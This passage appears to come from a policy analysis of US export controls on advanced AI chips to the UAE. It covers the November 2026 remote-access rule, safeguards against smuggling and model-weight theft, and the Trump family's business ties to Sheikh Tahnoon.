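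### What the November 2026 rule changes for the UAE

Until November 2026, American export law allowed data centres abroad to rent chips to Chinese companies unless a licence condition prevented it. BIS took the position in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The July rule made this gap more important in the UAE, because approved companies no longer needed individual licences to which BIS could attach conditions against such rentals.

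The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the gap with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipping chips. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

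The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, or fewer of the newer GB300s. That is a tiny part of the planned campus. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts data centres together if they are linked to share work and data as a single system. Even if the UAE splits its campus into a network of smaller sites, G42 might not be able to stay below the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's work among them.

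BIS applied this control to data centres "wherever located" and put it in Part 744. Since approval under the July rule does not override Part 744, the new control should apply to G42, Core42 and the American companies in the UAE even though they are on the approved-entity list. They still do not need a licence to receive chips for most customers, but they need one to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Companies that were already providing these services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

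Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt. BIS will review licence applications for the other services case by case.

The rule's second main change is a licence requirement for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. The UAE is not among them. But BIS warned in the full text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, which for the UAE could mean losing its place in A:5.

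BIS also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips that had remained in the regulations. In July, BIS had kept its restriction on those chips for the UAE by continuing to enforce that requirement there, so it is now technically unclear whether the restriction still applies. BIS's summary of the November rule does not mention the UAE, but it describes the licence requirement for the five countries as an addition to "the current license requirements", so BIS probably meant to leave the UAE's restriction and the approved-entity list in place. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

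## Do the safeguards answer the objections?

The safeguards answer the objections only in part. Smuggling chips out of Stargate UAE would be difficult, and since November 2026 a US rule has limited how much computing power Chinese companies can rent there. Protection against the theft of AI models depends mostly on G42 and its American partners, and no published safeguard prevents the Emirati state from using its chips for surveillance. Critics also object to a conflict of interest in Washington, because the UAE's national security adviser bought a large stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

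### What replaced the licence conditions

Until July 2026, the main safeguards came with the export licences. When BIS approved chips for G42 in November 2025, it attached security and reporting requirements. G42 said its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system approved under BIS guidelines, would govern how it deployed the chips. If G42 broke the conditions, Washington could refuse the next licence.

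The July rule ended that arrangement for companies on the approved-entity list. It does not require G42 or Core42 to keep the Regulated Technology Environment, accept audits or report who uses their chips. In Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the policy analysts Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that G42 can now buy millions of chips without the earlier security conditions. They also saw no sign of new Emirati security commitments in return. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disagrees. He said the change would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026). The governments never published the framework, so they may also have agreed on conditions privately.

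Some legal controls remain. Companies may not take part in a transaction they know involves an export violation, and Morgan Lewis notes that "knowing" includes being aware of a high probability of one. BIS can also take a company off the list, and it can use the April 2027 deadline to examine G42's record.

But G42 no longer has to satisfy American officials before it receives chips, so they now have to detect any problem afterwards. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that there would also no longer be room for debate within the administration over such exports.

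G42's own monitoring therefore matters more. In February 2026 the company announced a "Common Operating Picture", which it says will continuously verify where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before a House committee as a possible model for other large companies.

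It is unclear how much of this system exists. The UAE Embassy says it cryptographically tracks every workload, but a State Department summary of a late-March meeting said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department described only the Regulated Technology Environment as operational. Helberg called the new system "a voluntary framework", so G42 could presumably stop sharing the data without breaking export law, though it would risk its place on the list.

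### Smuggling chips to China

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an American advocacy group, told ABC News that large numbers of these chips would help China launch cyberattacks and build autonomous weapons that could sink American warships. The UAE is a plausible route for smugglers because it is a major trading hub. BIS said in the Federal Register that it was working to keep illicit procurement networks from exploiting the country's logistics links and new export status. The UAE is also the only country in group A:5 that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes, through which supplier countries coordinate their rules.

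BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with the Emirati authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods. G42 restricts access to its data centres, screens workers and visitors, and does not allow Chinese nationals to work there, according to Semafor. The company also uses only hardware made in Western countries, to avoid hidden Chinese access.

These measures should work fairly well at Stargate UAE. Its chips are installed in racks of 72 in a few guarded buildings operated by American companies, so an inspector could count them. Just Security's article is highly critical of the July rule but describes no case of chips leaving a G42 data centre. Smaller shipments through trading companies are harder to follow, but unlisted companies still need licences for them. Outsiders cannot check how well the measures work, because neither government appears to have published results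 from any inspection or from the audits promised in May 2025.

### Renting chips to Chinese customers

A Chinese company that rents computing power does not need to smuggle chips, and the July rule probably does not prevent such rentals. The rule exempts a shipment from licensing only if every end user is on the approved-entity list, but a cloud customer probably does not count as an end user. BIS does not treat cloud services as exports, and a customer who logs in from elsewhere never receives the chips. BIS did not address the point in the rule, but the opposite reading would be unworkable because an Emirati bank would have to join the list before it could rent any chips.

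Licence conditions previously limited remote access from China. After BIS published the July rule, Just Security warned that those limits had disappeared along with the licences. The November rule addressed much of this criticism by requiring a licence for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. For the little over four months between the two rules, G42's own screening seems to have been the main barrier to new Chinese customers at its data centres.

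The new rule still depends on knowing who the customer is. A Chinese company could rent through a front company in another country, or several could each rent a small amount under different names. G42 says it screens all its customers, and according to Semafor it also monitors its data centres for changes in computing load that might suggest someone is training a very powerful model. This monitoring should make one large project hard to hide, but it would be less useful against many small accounts. Relying on a cloud company to investigate the customers who pay it is also an obvious weakness.

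BIS's legal authority is also in some doubt. In December 2025, the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025) argued that under existing law the bureau "has no authority to require a license" when someone uses advanced chips remotely. The November rule partly avoids this problem by regulating the export of chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies. The part that covers customers who sign up after the chips are delivered seems more open to challenge.

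The Remote Access Security Act, which McCormick supports, would give BIS explicit authority. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Latham & Watkins (2026) reported that it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still a bill on 25 June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

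### Theft or seizure of AI models

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it, and can try to remove its safety restrictions. To run a model on chips in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to put a copy of the weights there. Hackers or a dishonest employee could steal that copy, and the Emirati state could in principle seize it.

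Semafor reports that G42 encrypts its computing systems and physically separates them from its security cameras and cooling equipment, so that an intruder cannot reach the servers through a poorly protected camera. OpenAI and Oracle are also due to operate Stargate UAE, which should limit the access G42's staff need. But encryption protects model weights best while they are stored or being sent. The computers normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the operators' access controls matter as well.

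Just Security argues that protecting model weights may become harder because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said the UAE had been a good partner in the Iran war, but that this did not necessarily mean it had "demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure". The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* took his remark from a Wall Street Journal report.

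Both arguments are about risks rather than an actual theft. There is also little public evidence that the defences work, since the companies do not appear to have published an independent security test of the site. Seizure seems less likely than theft, because the UAE would probably then lose access to American chips and models. OpenAI could reduce both risks by keeping its most powerful models out of Abu Dhabi, but it has not said publicly which models it will run there.

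### Computing power under Emirati control

The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies, and its national security adviser chairs G42, the company responsible for detecting misuse of the chips. This may matter little when the suspected user is Chinese, but it is a serious problem if the Emirati state is misusing the chips.

UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, can now buy advanced chips without a licence, and BIS published no condition about surveillance or human rights. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required a company such as G42 to give human-rights assurances to get trusted status. The July rule also makes Emirati agencies eligible to receive, without individual licences, some goods that BIS restricts for "crime control" reasons, a category that includes police equipment.

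American companies could refuse to support abusive uses of the machines they operate. In May 2025 Howard Lutnick promised that they would run the campus's data centres, but the July rule does not require this for approval. G42 can also buy chips for data centres that no American company operates.

Just Security argues that control over computing power may be one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, and that the administration gave it away for very little. Once American companies have tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment in Abu Dhabi, they may also press Washington to avoid disputes with the UAE. But the UAE will need American replacements as its chips age, so Washington will keep some influence.

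The administration replies that the UAE must match its data centres at home with investment in the United States. BIS said the July rule would give the UAE chips "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout". This is a reasonable answer if Emirati money pays for American data centres that nobody else would have financed, and if there are enough chips to fill the data centres in both countries. Neither government has published figures that would show whether these conditions hold.

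### The Trump family's business with Sheikh Tahnoon

On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, two of Sheikh Tahnoon's lieutenants signed a contract to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial. The Trump family had launched the cryptocurrency company in 2024 with relatives of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon received a 49 percent stake. Trump's son Eric signed for World Liberty, according to The Block's *President Trump says he was unaware of $500 million UAE investment*.

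The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase on 31 January 2026, and World Liberty confirmed it to Weiss (2026, *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*). The buyers paid half the price up front. KION, citing the Journal, reported that $187 million of this went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to Witkoff family entities. Weiss also reports that the two men who signed for Sheikh Tahnoon held top positions at G42.

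MGX gave World Liberty a second large piece of business. Shortly before the Abu Dhabi ceremony in May 2025, MGX announced that it would use World Liberty's USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. USD1 is a stablecoin, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. Stablecoin issuers usually invest the dollars they receive and keep the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year while the tokens remained in circulation.

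Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the World Liberty purchase "corruption, plain and simple". When BIS announced the July rule, she cited Trump's financial disclosure and said he had made $263 million in connection with the purchase. She also called on Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to testify about "this corrupt deal", according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews. Other Democrats joined her in asking for hearings on whether the investments had influenced chip exports and arms sales.

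Trump said he had not known about the investment and that his sons were handling such matters. The White House said there was no conflict of interest because his children manage his assets in a trust. *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment* (Bruggeman and Brennan, 2026) points out that a blind trust would normally have an independent trustee. World Liberty said that neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the transaction and that any claim of a link to chip policy was "100% false". G42 did not immediately respond to Weiss's questions.

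The documented payments show a serious conflict of interest, but not that Trump traded chips for money. The administration had other reasons to approve the exports, including lobbying by American technology companies and, later, Emirati help in the war. The Commerce Department also made G42 wait ten months after the purchase for its first authorisation under Trump, and then approved far fewer chips than the company had asked for. CNBC found no evidence in the July rule that the UAE's dealings with World Liberty had influenced it.

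That is weak reassurance, though, since an official rule would be unlikely to mention such an influence. BIS also promised to treat MGX's licence applications favourably without explaining why it singled out that company. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, said Trump might have made the same decision on the chips without the money, but that there was no way to know.

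The business relationship has continued. In August 2026 the Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon and his co-investors also held 49 percent of the holding company for World Liberty's planned bank, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). A federal banking regulator had given the bank preliminary approval a few weeks earlier.

### The case for the deal

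Defenders of the partnership argue that if the UAE does not build its AI industry on American technology, it will eventually build it on China's. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a pre-deal study by the Washington think tank CSIS, called the country a "critical test case" for dealing with states that want good relations with both powers. In January 2026 Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, described the UAE and G42 as a critical partner, according to the AAP press release *U.S. AI Advisor Sacks Highlights UAE and G42 as Critical Partners*. He emphasised the need for trusted partners that could supply gigawatts of power and would use American technology.

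G42's history supports this argument. The company removed its Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments when it wanted American chips. But it did so while Washington could still refuse each licence, and the July rule gave up much of that leverage. Just Security saw no Emirati concessions on relations with China or Russia in return for the rule. It also notes that MGX has put more money into a Paris data centre anchored by the French AI company Mistral, which suggests Abu Dhabi wants options outside both American and Chinese technology.

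Defenders also argue that American companies would control most of the computing power. In 2025, they could point to the reported plan to give those companies four-fifths of the chips. Critics replied that Washington had raised the annual limit under discussion from 100,000 chips to 500,000 without tightening the security obligations, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. The July rule sets neither a limit on chips nor a minimum American share, so both arguments are out of date. American companies may still get most of the capacity because they have more customers and experience than G42. Just Security accepts that Washington would gain more oversight of G42 if it becomes mostly American-owned, as Emirati officials have reportedly promised.

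The deal also brings Emirati money to the United States. The UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships* cites investments in the American AI companies Anthropic and xAI, and says Core42 is tripling its US data-centre capacity. The Core42 expansion is more relevant because the White House described the matching pledge in terms of data centres, and buying shares in an AI company does not necessarily lead to new ones.
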